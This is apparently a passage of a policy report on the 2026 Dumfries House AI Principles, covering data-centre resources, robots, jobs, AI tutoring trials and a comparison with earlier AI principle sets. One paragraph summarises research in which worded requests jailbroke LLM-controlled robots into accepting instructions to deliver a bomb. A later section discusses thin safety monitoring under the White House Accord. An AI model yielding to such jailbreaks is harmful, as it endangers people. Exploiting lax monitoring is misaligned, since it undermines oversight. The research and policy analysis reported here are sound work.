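The only practical implication reported on this subject concerns data centres. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that the document acknowledges the local backlash against them and warns that those built without involving the community, or that damage the environment, may not last environmentally or politically. This is more a prediction than a duty. It appeals to a company's self-interest, since a developer that ignores its neighbours could lose its investment, but it will have little effect on a developer that expects no such loss.

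### Electricity and water

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected this to more than double by 2030. These figures include uses other than AI, but AI is the main reason for the expected growth.

The global share understates the problem in places where data centres cluster. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses as much electricity as about 320,000 British homes. The National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of British engineering bodies, warned in *Foundations for environmentally sustainable AI* (2025) that AI's demand would strain local grids even under conservative forecasts. Britain already needed about 2.7 times as much wind and solar capacity to meet its 2030 target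 for clean power, and each new data centre adds to electricity demand.

Water is even more of a local issue. American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. That is less than half a day of the country's public water supply. The power stations that supplied their electricity consumed about twelve times as much. But a data centre that evaporates water to cool its computers needs the most water in summer, when the local river may be low and the town may have little to spare.

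Much of this water is also fit to drink. The National Engineering Policy Centre noted that about 78% of the water Google withdrew in 2023 came from drinkable sources. A company can avoid evaporating water by cooling its computers with fans and chillers, but these usually need more electricity. A data centre that advertises very low water use may therefore have moved some of the damage to a power station. Cooling with treated waste water avoids part of this trade-off, if a treatment works is nearby.

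### Local opposition

Many of Britain's existing and proposed data centres are in areas short of water. *Water use in data centre and AI appendix 2*, a paper on the British government's website, lists Oxfordshire, Cambridgeshire and parts of East Anglia among the severely water-stressed areas where data centres exist or are planned. Some of these are in AI Growth Zones, which the government created to attract data centres. The paper warns of harm to wildlife and of public opposition, and recommends national targets to stop using drinking water for cooling.

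The government also wants to build quickly. Britain has about 520 data centres and plans for more than 100 others, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *AI data centres in the UK*. Many will count as critical national infrastructure, which typically speeds up planning permission. Faster decisions leave residents less time to find out what a developer is proposing and to object.

A dispute at Iver, a village in Buckinghamshire, shows how this can go wrong. The council refused permission for a large data centre on a former landfill site, but ministers overruled it in July 2025. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, went to court because the government hadn't required a full environmental assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that its decision was legally flawed and that the court should quash the permission. The government had relied on measures to limit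 the damage without making sure the developer would have to carry them out.

The Iver case supports the Dumfries House warning, because overruling local people and skipping the assessment delayed the developer. But the campaigners succeeded because they had a law to rely on and lawyers to argue the case. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, had less success against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which shows that a company can sometimes outlast its opponents by building quickly. xAI powered a data centre there with gas turbines that had no air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods complained about the air. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the data centre kept running.

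International officials have given similar warnings. BusinessGreen's *COP31* (2026) reported that at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said AI companies' licence to operate was "already on thin ice" and suggested that regulation could follow. In June, UN scientists had asked governments to include AI infrastructure in their planning for energy, water and land, according to BusinessGreen's *UN scientists call for responsible AI ecosystem to tackle technology's growing footprint* (2026). This would help with a problem that no single company can solve, since five data centres might each take a reasonable amount of water from a river and together drain it.

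### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders often can't check whether a data centre is damaging the environment. CIBSE Journal's *Engineering responsible AI* points out that operators may treat their energy and water figures as commercially sensitive. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Engineering policy* describes a call to extend mandatory reporting to AI's energy use, water use and carbon emissions, and to the recycling of old data centre equipment. Companies could also publish this information voluntarily.

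Which figures a company publishes matters as much as whether it publishes them. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, but the company reported that emissions from their energy fell by 12%. Both figures can be right, because companies may count the clean electricity they buy under contract as reducing their emissions, even if a data centre sometimes runs on power from a gas plant. These contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms, but someone who lives near the gas plant would want to know what the data centre draws from the local grid.

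Figures for a single request can also mislead. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. A billion such requests a day would need about 10 megawatts, which is modest for a large company. The figure left out the energy used to train the models. If a few users set AI agents to work for hours, total consumption could also rise steeply while the median barely changed.

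For each data centre, a company that wanted to show it was keeping to the principle could publish at least the following:

| What to publish | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Electricity use by hour, including from generators on the site | An annual total hides demand at times when the grid is short of clean power |
| Emissions with and without clean-energy contracts | The figure without contracts shows what the site's power causes locally, and the figure with them reflects the clean electricity the company has paid for |
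| Water use by month and source | A site can use little water over a year and still take too much in a drought |
| Materials used and equipment recycled | Mining and waste cause damage far from the site |
| Residents' objections and what the company changed as a result | A public meeting proves little if the plans were already final |

The company should publish forecasts of the first three before it builds, so residents can compare them with the results. An independent auditor could check the figures without revealing trade secrets such as how many chips a new model needed.

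Microsoft, which took part in the Dumfries House talks, promised in January 2026 to use 40% less water for each unit of computing by 2030 and to put back more water than it takes. Under the first promise, its total water use could still rise if it does enough extra computing. The second is useful only if the company restores water to the same river system, since a new wetland 200 miles away won't help a village whose wells are dry.

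### Advice for organisations that use AI

Sir John Lazar said the Royal Academy of Engineering had published a guide to sustainable AI adoption in the week the Principles appeared. The guide is relevant to the hospitals, councils and businesses that use AI, as well as to the few companies that build data centres. Organisations that use AI have some influence over their suppliers, because a supplier is more likely to measure its water use if a large customer won't sign a contract without the figures.

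The Academy had already been making this argument to smaller firms. Gillings, who leads its work on AI and sustainability, suggests in *The benefits of a sustainability-first approach to AI adoption* that firms which consider sustainability when they buy and use AI may gain more than a smaller environmental footprint. The easiest gain is saving money, since a model that needs less computing usually costs less to run.

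Defra, the British government's environment department, similarly advises its staff to choose the smallest model that meets their needs, use AI only when it is the best option, and measure the energy it uses. For example, a council doesn't need a frontier model to sort emails into ten categories. But a small model that makes more mistakes could waste more energy than it saves if staff have to repeat the work, so the council should test both models on the same emails.

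### Can AI cut emissions elsewhere?

The main argument for tolerating AI's environmental harm is that AI could prevent more damage than it causes. HSF Kramer's *Building a Sustainable Future* lists some of the ways: AI could save energy, balance supply and demand on the grid, reduce waste and monitor ecosystems. If this is right, blocking a data centre could make climate change worse.

There is good evidence that AI can do this in particular cases. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy for cooling Google's data centres by up to 40%. In 2023 American Airlines pilots used AI forecasts on 70 test flights to avoid air where their planes would leave contrails, the vapour trails that trap heat. Contrails fell by 54%, although the planes that changed course burned about 2% more fuel.

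The evidence for savings across the whole economy is much weaker. The International Energy Agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, more than four times the emissions from all data centres in its central projection for that year. However, the Agency saw no sign that industries were on course to adopt the applications that widely, while the data centres are already under construction.

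Some savings could also lead to more consumption. If self-driving cars make travel cheaper and more pleasant, people may drive further or stop taking the train. An oil company can use the same AI methods to find more oil. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues call AI's environmental impact uncertain, with large opportunities and large risks. Part of the uncertainty comes from discoveries that nobody can count in advance. A much cheaper battery, for example, could matter more than all the savings in the Agency's estimate.

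A company should therefore get credit for savings it has measured, not for savings that AI in general might make one day. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Responsible AI* describes the Academy's November 2026 advice to the British government on AI in the energy system. The Academy recommended using AI where it improves a defined decision and has measurable benefits. An electricity company could meet this standard by using AI to manage half of its substations for a year and comparing them with the rest. Even a large saving there wouldn't help a village that had run short of water near a data centre.

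### Robots, vehicles and infrastructure

Constantin also reports the heading on the physical world, but press reports don't explain what it means in practice. The most natural reading is that the other nine principles also apply when AI controls a machine. For instance, a delivery robot should be safe by design, and someone should be accountable for what it does. The heading could also cover the buildings and power lines that AI needs.

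AI already controls many machines. *Smart Machines Strategy 2035*, an independent report to the British government, lists vehicles, warehouse systems, factories and inspection equipment as examples, and predicts that such machines will be ubiquitous by 2035. Google DeepMind and Nvidia, which both took part in the Dumfries House talks, make AI models for robots. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that existing policies for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles are not enough for AI that can learn and act in the physical world.

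People usually have time to notice a chatbot's mistake before it causes harm. For example, a customer who gets bad advice from a pharmacy's chatbot can ask a pharmacist before taking the medicine. A self-driving car's mistake leaves much less time, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 metres every second. It can also injure pedestrians who never agreed to use the product, and the company can't undo those injuries by correcting the software afterwards.

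Switching a machine off may not make it safe either. Unlike a chatbot, a drone becomes dangerous when it stops working, because it falls out of the sky. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm this, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake within an hour. The risk of simultaneous failure is greater still if one AI system runs a region's power or water supply.

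Robots that use language models can also have the weaknesses of chatbots. Robey and colleagues showed in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) that carefully worded requests could get past the safeguards of three such systems. In their tests, a robot dog accepted instructions to deliver a bomb, whereas a chatbot could only have written about delivering one.

### Who answers for a driverless car

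In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over to a safe place and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

The human driver, who fled, was responsible for the first collision. Nobody was driving the taxi, so the company that had designed and operated it was responsible for the dragging. The engineers had designed the taxi to pull over after a crash as a safety measure, which is sensible after most minor crashes. A human driver would probably have got out to look for the woman before moving the car.

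Cruise then made its position much worse by failing to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise's chief executive resigned. The company later admitted submitting a false report to a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. This accountability depended on regulators who could demand the video and take away a permit, powers that a voluntary principle does not give anyone.

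British law would make some of these questions easier. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to prove which part of the software failed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in the second half of 2027, requires a named company to be responsible for how each self-driving vehicle behaves. It also makes it a crime for that company to hide important safety information from regulators, and senior managers can be liable.

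No similar scheme covers most other robots. Suppose a care home's robot drops a patient while lifting her out of bed. The robot's manufacturer might blame the company that supplied the AI model, which might blame the care home for ignoring the instructions. In the EU, revised product liability rules that cover software apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, so the patient could claim from the manufacturer even if the fault was in the software. British law is less clear about software, and the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing it. Meanwhile, a manufacturer that took the principle seriously could promise in its contracts to compensate injured patients first and settle any dispute with its suppliers afterwards. The robot would also need to record what it sensed and did, because otherwise nobody may be able to tell why it dropped her.

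## Sharing benefits, work and education

Suppose the care home's robot is safe and reliable, and halves the time staff spend lifting residents. The manager could give staff more time to talk with residents, raise staff pay, lower the home's fees or dismiss some employees. Three headline principles bear on this choice: that AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, that AI can and should expand fulfilling work, and that it can and should improve education for the young and the disadvantaged.

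Most of the reported detail on what these principles mean in practice comes from Faisal, who writes for a small outlet, so it is less certain than the headings. By this account, the burdens to be shared include AI's use of energy, water and land. AI should also create good jobs, protect the entry-level roles in which young people start, and widen access to education, especially for poorer young people.

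That last point is narrower than the heading. "The young and the disadvantaged" could include a pupil at an expensive private school and an unemployed man of 50, but "poorer young people" excludes both. A company deciding who should get its tutoring software free would need to know which group the document means.

By contrast, the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 deals mainly with risks such as cyber-attacks and doesn't cover jobs or the distribution of income, as 王 and 吴 (2026) point out in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*.

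### What "fairly" could mean

Neither the heading nor the Ditchley Foundation's announcement defines "fairly". It could mean that everyone can use AI on similar terms, that people who lose out receive compensation, or that everyone gets a share of the profits.

Suppose an AI translation service makes a profit of £100 million a year and puts 1,000 translators out of work. Equal access might mean the company offers the service cheaply to clinics in poor countries, but the translators would get only the use of the service that replaced them. Compensation might mean it pays each translator £20,000 towards retraining, or £20 million in total. If the company instead shared a tenth of its profit equally among the British population, each person, including each translator, would receive about 14p.

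Equal access is the easiest of these for a company to accept, since low prices also attract customers. It matters most between countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned in July 2026 that AI could widen global inequality unless countries cooperated (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). But companies alone can't guarantee access. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) cites a US government order restricting Anthropic's frontier models as proof that Europe could lose access to advanced AI overnight. Equal access can also conflict with prudence, for example when a developer lets only vetted researchers use a drug-designing model.

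Compensation fits the heading's wording best, because it deals with burdens as well as benefits. But it is hard to find the people who lost out and decide who should pay them. For example, the company that built a translation service never employed the translators who lost work to it. A graduate who would have become a translator five years earlier, but now can't find a first job, has no employer to claim from. People who live near a data centre are easier to find, and 王 and 吴 suggest that developers negotiate with them over help with bills, local hiring and training, and that the developers then publish what they have done.

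Sharing the profits from AI avoids the need to identify who has lost out. Liam Byrne, a British MP, called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), to help build the machines and share the wealth from them. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signers, wants AI to pay for a permanent, unconditional income for everyone. It argues that everyone is owed a return because AI learned from everyone's writing and pictures and relies on publicly funded research. By that argument, a Nigerian novelist whose books helped to train a model would have as good a claim as a British one, but a British fund would probably pay only people in Britain.

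Paying everyone in Britain £1,000 a year would cost about £69 billion, which is most of what the government raises from corporation tax. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so Britain can tax only part of their profits. A fund that owned shares in these companies could collect some of the rest, but taxpayers would lose money if the shares fell.

| Meaning of "fairly" | What a company would have to do | What a government would have to do |
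|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Offer its models at prices that poorer users and countries can afford | Pay for internet connections and devices, and cut off other countries only for strong security reasons |
| Compensation for those who lose | Retrain or pay the staff it replaces, and make good any damage near its data centres | Support people whose employer won't or can't, and decide which companies should pay for it |
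| A share in the profits | Give a fixed part of its profits or shares to a public fund | Tax AI profits or invest in AI companies, and pay the proceeds to everyone |

A company could adopt the cheapest of these policies and claim to have met the principle. To prevent this, the document would have to specify who has obligations to workers whose jobs disappear.

### Wages and the share that goes to workers

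The broadest evidence on the heading about work is workers' share of national income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total earned by everyone in the economy, in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first in many decades in which the share is below half. Each percentage point is worth more than $300 billion a year.

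The fall in workers' share of national income is bad news for anyone who hoped they would get most of the gains from AI, but we can't tell from it how much AI contributed. The share was above 55% in 1970 and had fallen a long way before the first modern chatbot. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. AI could also lower the share without replacing anybody, because the companies that sell chips and computing power are making huge profits from the building boom. And workers can be better off even with a smaller share, for example if national income grows by 4% and pay by 3%.

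### Entry-level jobs

If Faisal's account is right, the document pays particular attention to entry-level jobs, which have become much harder to find. *The impact of AI on entry-level jobs* (Fairfull, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that entry-level jobs requiring a degree had fallen by two thirds since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Alan Milburn's interim review for the government, cited in Wadds' *The kicked-away career ladder*, found that nearly a million people aged 16 to 24 in Britain, or one in eight, are not in work, education or training, and that 84% of them want to be.

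The fall came after ChatGPT's release, but these numbers don't prove that ChatGPT caused it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and British employers' payroll taxes went up in 2025. Many of the young people in Milburn's review would never have applied for the office jobs that AI does best.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) comes closer to isolating AI's effect, using payroll records for millions of American workers. It compares occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with those in which it can't. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of older workers in the same occupations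 didn't fall. One explanation is that AI can replace knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained through years of work.

The comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that struggling companies stopped hiring everyone. But companies may still have chosen to spend less on software in particular, starting with junior staff because losing them would do the least damage.

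By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and found essentially no effect on either. But an average over all ages can hide a loss among the youngest, and the records stopped in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now. Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably kept some young people out of a first job in a few occupations, but that it doesn't explain most of the fall in entry-level hiring, at least up to 2025.

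The British government acknowledges that AI will replace some work but expects new jobs to make up for it. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, it said that "new jobs will be created". Earlier technologies did create new jobs, but the next ones may come too late for someone who needs work this year, and AI may become able to do them too.

### More output, but is the work better?

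The evidence that AI helps people produce more is stronger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the company had to undo did not rise.

Some of this increase may have come from the order itself, because a developer whose boss counts code changes can split one large change into two small ones. Customers also care about finished products, not code changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

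If developers can do twice as much, the company needs only half of them to do the same work. It will keep them all only if it wants twice as much software. It might want that, since cheaper software makes more projects worth doing, but this will vary by industry. A care home, for example, can't double its number of residents just because lifting them takes less time.

None of these studies measures whether the work is fulfilling. A developer who used to solve difficult problems and now spends the day checking code written by AI may be more productive but like the job less. The same may be true of an official who has 29 seconds to approve each recommendation. Someone whose AI system takes over the expense forms may like the job more. A company could find out by introducing AI in half of its teams, chosen at random, and asking everyone the same questions about their work before the change and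 a year after it.

To protect entry-level roles, an employer could keep hiring beginners and give them real problems to attempt before they see the AI's answer. This costs money, and a rival that trains nobody can hire the trained workers away three years later. As 王 and 吴 point out, cutting staff may make sense for each company but harm the economy when many do it. Companies were already reluctant to pay for training before AI became a reason to hire fewer beginners, as the Ditchley Foundation observed in a paper for its February 2024 conference on the subject.

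### Trials of AI tutoring

The claim about education has better support, because researchers can give an AI tutor to randomly chosen pupils and compare them with the rest. De Simone and colleagues did this in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study of more than 700 pupils at public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, one group attended after-school English sessions where they used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with a teacher's guidance. The other group had no extra sessions. In a written test at the end, the first group scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

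That is a large gain for six weeks, but the pupils who got the chatbot also got extra lessons and a teacher's attention, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from AI. A third group with extra lessons but no chatbot would have helped to measure that.

Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the Dumfries House talks, ran a British trial with the education company Eedi to compare AI with human tutors. The trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), involved 165 pupils at five secondary schools, who got help by text message when they made a mistake in maths. After help from the AI, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. A human tutor checked every message before the AI sent it, and approved about three quarters with little or no change. The trial was small, and the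 company that made the AI helped to run it, but it suggests that a supervised AI tutor can be about as good as a human one. Since one person can supervise several conversations, many more pupils could have a tutor.

An ordinary chatbot can harm learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey different kinds of help with maths practice. Those with a standard chatbot did much better in practice than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Many had asked the chatbot for the answers. A version that gave hints instead avoided most of this harm, but didn't raise exam scores.

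### Do disadvantaged pupils gain as much?

In the Nigerian trial, pupils of all abilities improved, but those who had started with better marks gained more. Low marks aren't the same as poverty, and all the pupils attended public schools in a poor country. Still, the result shows how AI could help everyone while widening the gap between them. If a pupil on 40 marks gains 3 and a pupil on 60 gains 6, both have learned more, but the gap has grown from 20 marks to 23. This would count as a success under the heading, which calls for AI to expand the benefits of education for disadvantaged people but not to help them catch up.

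AI may do more for weaker pupils when it helps the person teaching them. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 900 human tutors and 1,800 American pupils from underserved communities. Pupils whose tutors had an AI assistant suggesting what to say next were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Poorer pupils often have less experienced teachers, so a tool that helps those teachers most could narrow the attainment gap.

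Schools' ability to use these tools is also unequal. In a survey for the Sutton Trust, a British charity that works on social mobility, 45% of private-school teachers had received formal training in AI, compared with 21% in state schools. The government announced in January 2026 that AI tutoring could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year in England, and it wants the tools to be ready for schools by the end of 2027. If it gave them to randomly chosen schools a year before the rest, it could find out whether poorer pupils gain as much as their classmates. Children would also need the same protections against manipulation by AI tutors as by companion chatbots.

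Better education may be worth less if there are fewer jobs afterwards. HEPI's *Educating for the AI economy* argues that access to university isn't enough if the usual routes into graduate work narrow, because first jobs are where graduates learn by doing and meet the people who help them later. A pupil from a poor family, whose parents know nobody in law or banking, has the most to lose.

### What companies can do and what needs a government

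AI companies can do several of these things on their own. They can offer schools a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, pay for independent trials of it, and charge less in poorer countries. They can also keep hiring beginners. Because they see how thousands of businesses use their models, they could publish figures on which tasks customers are automating, without naming the customers. That would give colleges and governments some warning about which jobs may disappear.

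But a free tutor is little use to a child with no quiet place to work, and only schools and governments can supply the teachers who made the Nigerian lessons possible. Employment law and the benefits system, not AI companies, determine how much notice other employers must give their staff and what those staff live on after they leave. Riso notes that real wages lagged behind productivity for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until labour laws, education and social insurance spread the gains.

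Tax systems may make the problem worse. A British employer pays £3,750 a year in National Insurance, a payroll tax, on a £30,000 salary, but pays none on an AI system that does the same work. If companies replaced 100,000 employees on that salary with AI, the government would lose £375 million a year from this tax alone, while more people would need its help.

王 and 吴 suggest a levy on companies that replace staff with AI on a large scale, to pay for unemployment benefits, retraining and pensions. They would base it on profits and changes in the wage bill instead of the number of AI agents, and reward companies that find new work for their staff. They say the idea needs more study. One problem is that a new company with five employees and 1,000 AI agents would not owe the levy, because it would have replaced nobody. It could take business from an older competitor that paid the levy, and the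 competitor's staff would lose their jobs anyway. A general tax on profits would reach both companies, though it would also fall on those that had never used AI.

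## How the text compares with earlier sets of AI principles

People were calling for AI's gains to be shared fairly long before the Dumfries House meeting. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought more than 100 researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed on 23 principles, including one that the prosperity AI creates should benefit all of humanity. Governments, companies and the Vatican have since written many more sets of principles. Most of the Dumfries House headings closely resemble something in an earlier set, and some of the earlier texts set much more demanding standards for companies.

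### Principles from 2017 to 2021

The organisers at Asilomar kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it. Thousands of people later signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. They signed as individuals, so Hassabis's signature didn't commit DeepMind, and nobody checks whether the signers follow the principles.

The Asilomar AI Principles are unusually direct about extreme risks. They call for planning against existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, strict controls on AI that can improve or copy itself, and cooperation between developers so that they don't cut corners on safety in a race. None of the ten Dumfries House headings mentions racing, although racing was the subject that divided the industry in September 2026.

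The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments agreed the text after a group of experts did the preparatory work. Its 47 adherents include the US, Britain and the European Union. The five principles for AI systems cover inclusive growth and sustainability, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Five recommendations for governments include investing in research and preparing workers for change. The OECD can't penalise a government that ignores them, but it reports on what its members have done. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

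The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, issued the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister signed it first, and Cisco and leaders of several religions signed later. Paolo Benanti, the Vatican adviser on the reported guest list for Dumfries House, helped develop it. Signatories agree to follow six principles, including transparency, inclusion and impartiality, but they don't have to report on their progress. Microsoft had therefore signed a short ethical statement with a famous sponsor six years before the King's summit.

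UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, produced a much longer text. Twenty-four experts drafted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, governments negotiated the wording, and 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. The US was not a member at the time. Under the Recommendation, member states should turn the text into national policy and report to UNESCO on how they have done so. Governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating citizens on their behaviour. As a rule, people should not hand decisions about life and death to AI.

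### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments turned to frontier AI after ChatGPT appeared. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reproduces. They accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intended or not, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. Including China was an achievement that the Dumfries House talks may not have matched. But the declaration only encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce the dangers, and put no duties on them.

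The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went much further. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

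The Seoul text is weak because it lets each company choose its own thresholds. If a new model tripled the chance that an untrained person succeeds at a difficult laboratory task, a company that had set its limit at doubling the chance would have to hold the model back. A company that had set its limit at five times could release it, and both would have kept their promise. A red line that applied to everyone would remove this difference only if it included a number, and no press report of the Dumfries House red lines includes one.

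All six companies that Ditchley named had already made the Seoul commitments when they helped write the Dumfries House Principles, though Nvidia did so after the Seoul summit. The Dumfries House Principles describe prudence at the frontier as common sense. The Seoul commitments were more specific about what prudence involves and set a deadline.

### The White House Accord and its dates

Twelve days after the Dumfries House summit, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text with a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which now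 belongs to SpaceX.

The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
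3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These promises had no dates for the first two months. On 3 December, the day before the reception at Buckingham Palace, officials from Trump's AI task force met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse gives the same date for the independent review committees, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for both.

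The order is a little odd, because the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. They could spend January learning how each company operates, but they would have no common standard to measure it against. The standards matter a great deal because, without them, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. For example, a company's control against hacking might be a program that reads only 1% of its models' activity records. A good minimum standard would specify how much of the activity a company has to monitor.

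The Accord has the companies meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may largely be writing the standards they will be judged by. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding", but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Accord carries no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

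The Accord is much easier to check than the Dumfries House Principles. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask OpenAI to name its auditor and find out whether it has one. No press report of the Dumfries House text mentions anything a company must do by a particular date.

The Accord is also much narrower. It would not help a patient whose hospital used an ordinary AI system to refuse treatment, or a village whose river supplied a data centre. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI took part in both texts, but the other companies differ. Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the Principles but didn't sign the Accord, so its deadlines don't apply to them. Meta and SpaceX signed the Accord but are not among the companies Ditchley names.

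### The texts side by side

In the table, "reported" marks content of the Dumfries House document that comes from press accounts and not from its headings.

| Text | Authors | Named adherents | Red lines | Human decisions | Environment | Work and education | Reporting or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Participants in a Future of Life Institute conference | Thousands of individuals | None, but asks people to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons | People choose whether and how to delegate | No principle | Shared prosperity; research on keeping people's resources and purpose | None |
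| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Experts, then governments | 47, including the EU | None | Human oversight, and the means to override or shut down harmful systems | Part of the first principle | Training, and support for workers who lose jobs | OECD reports on governments' progress |
| Rome Call (2020) | Pontifical Academy for Life | Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, a UN agency, religious leaders and others | Never use AI to exploit people | Designers and deployers take responsibility | AI should support the planet | Education is one of three main themes | None |
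| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 24 experts, then governments | 193 states | No social scoring or mass surveillance | Life-and-death decisions stay with people, as a rule | One of four core values | A policy chapter on each | States report to UNESCO |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments | 28 countries and the EU | None | Lists human oversight as an issue to address | Only as something AI could help with | Only as areas that already use AI | Encourages developers to be open about risks |
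| Seoul commitments (2024) | British and South Korean governments, with companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company sets its own | No specific rule | None | None | Each company publishes a safety framework |
| White House Accord (2026) | US government and six companies | The six companies | None, but models should not hack in unintended ways | A board committee oversees controls | None reported | None reported | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
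| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Ditchley ran the talks; no named drafter | No list of signatories | Reported: biological weapons, unauthorised self-copying, attacks on critical systems | Accountability where stakes are ultimate; reported: only people decide to kill or convict | Part of a "must" heading | A heading on each | None reported |

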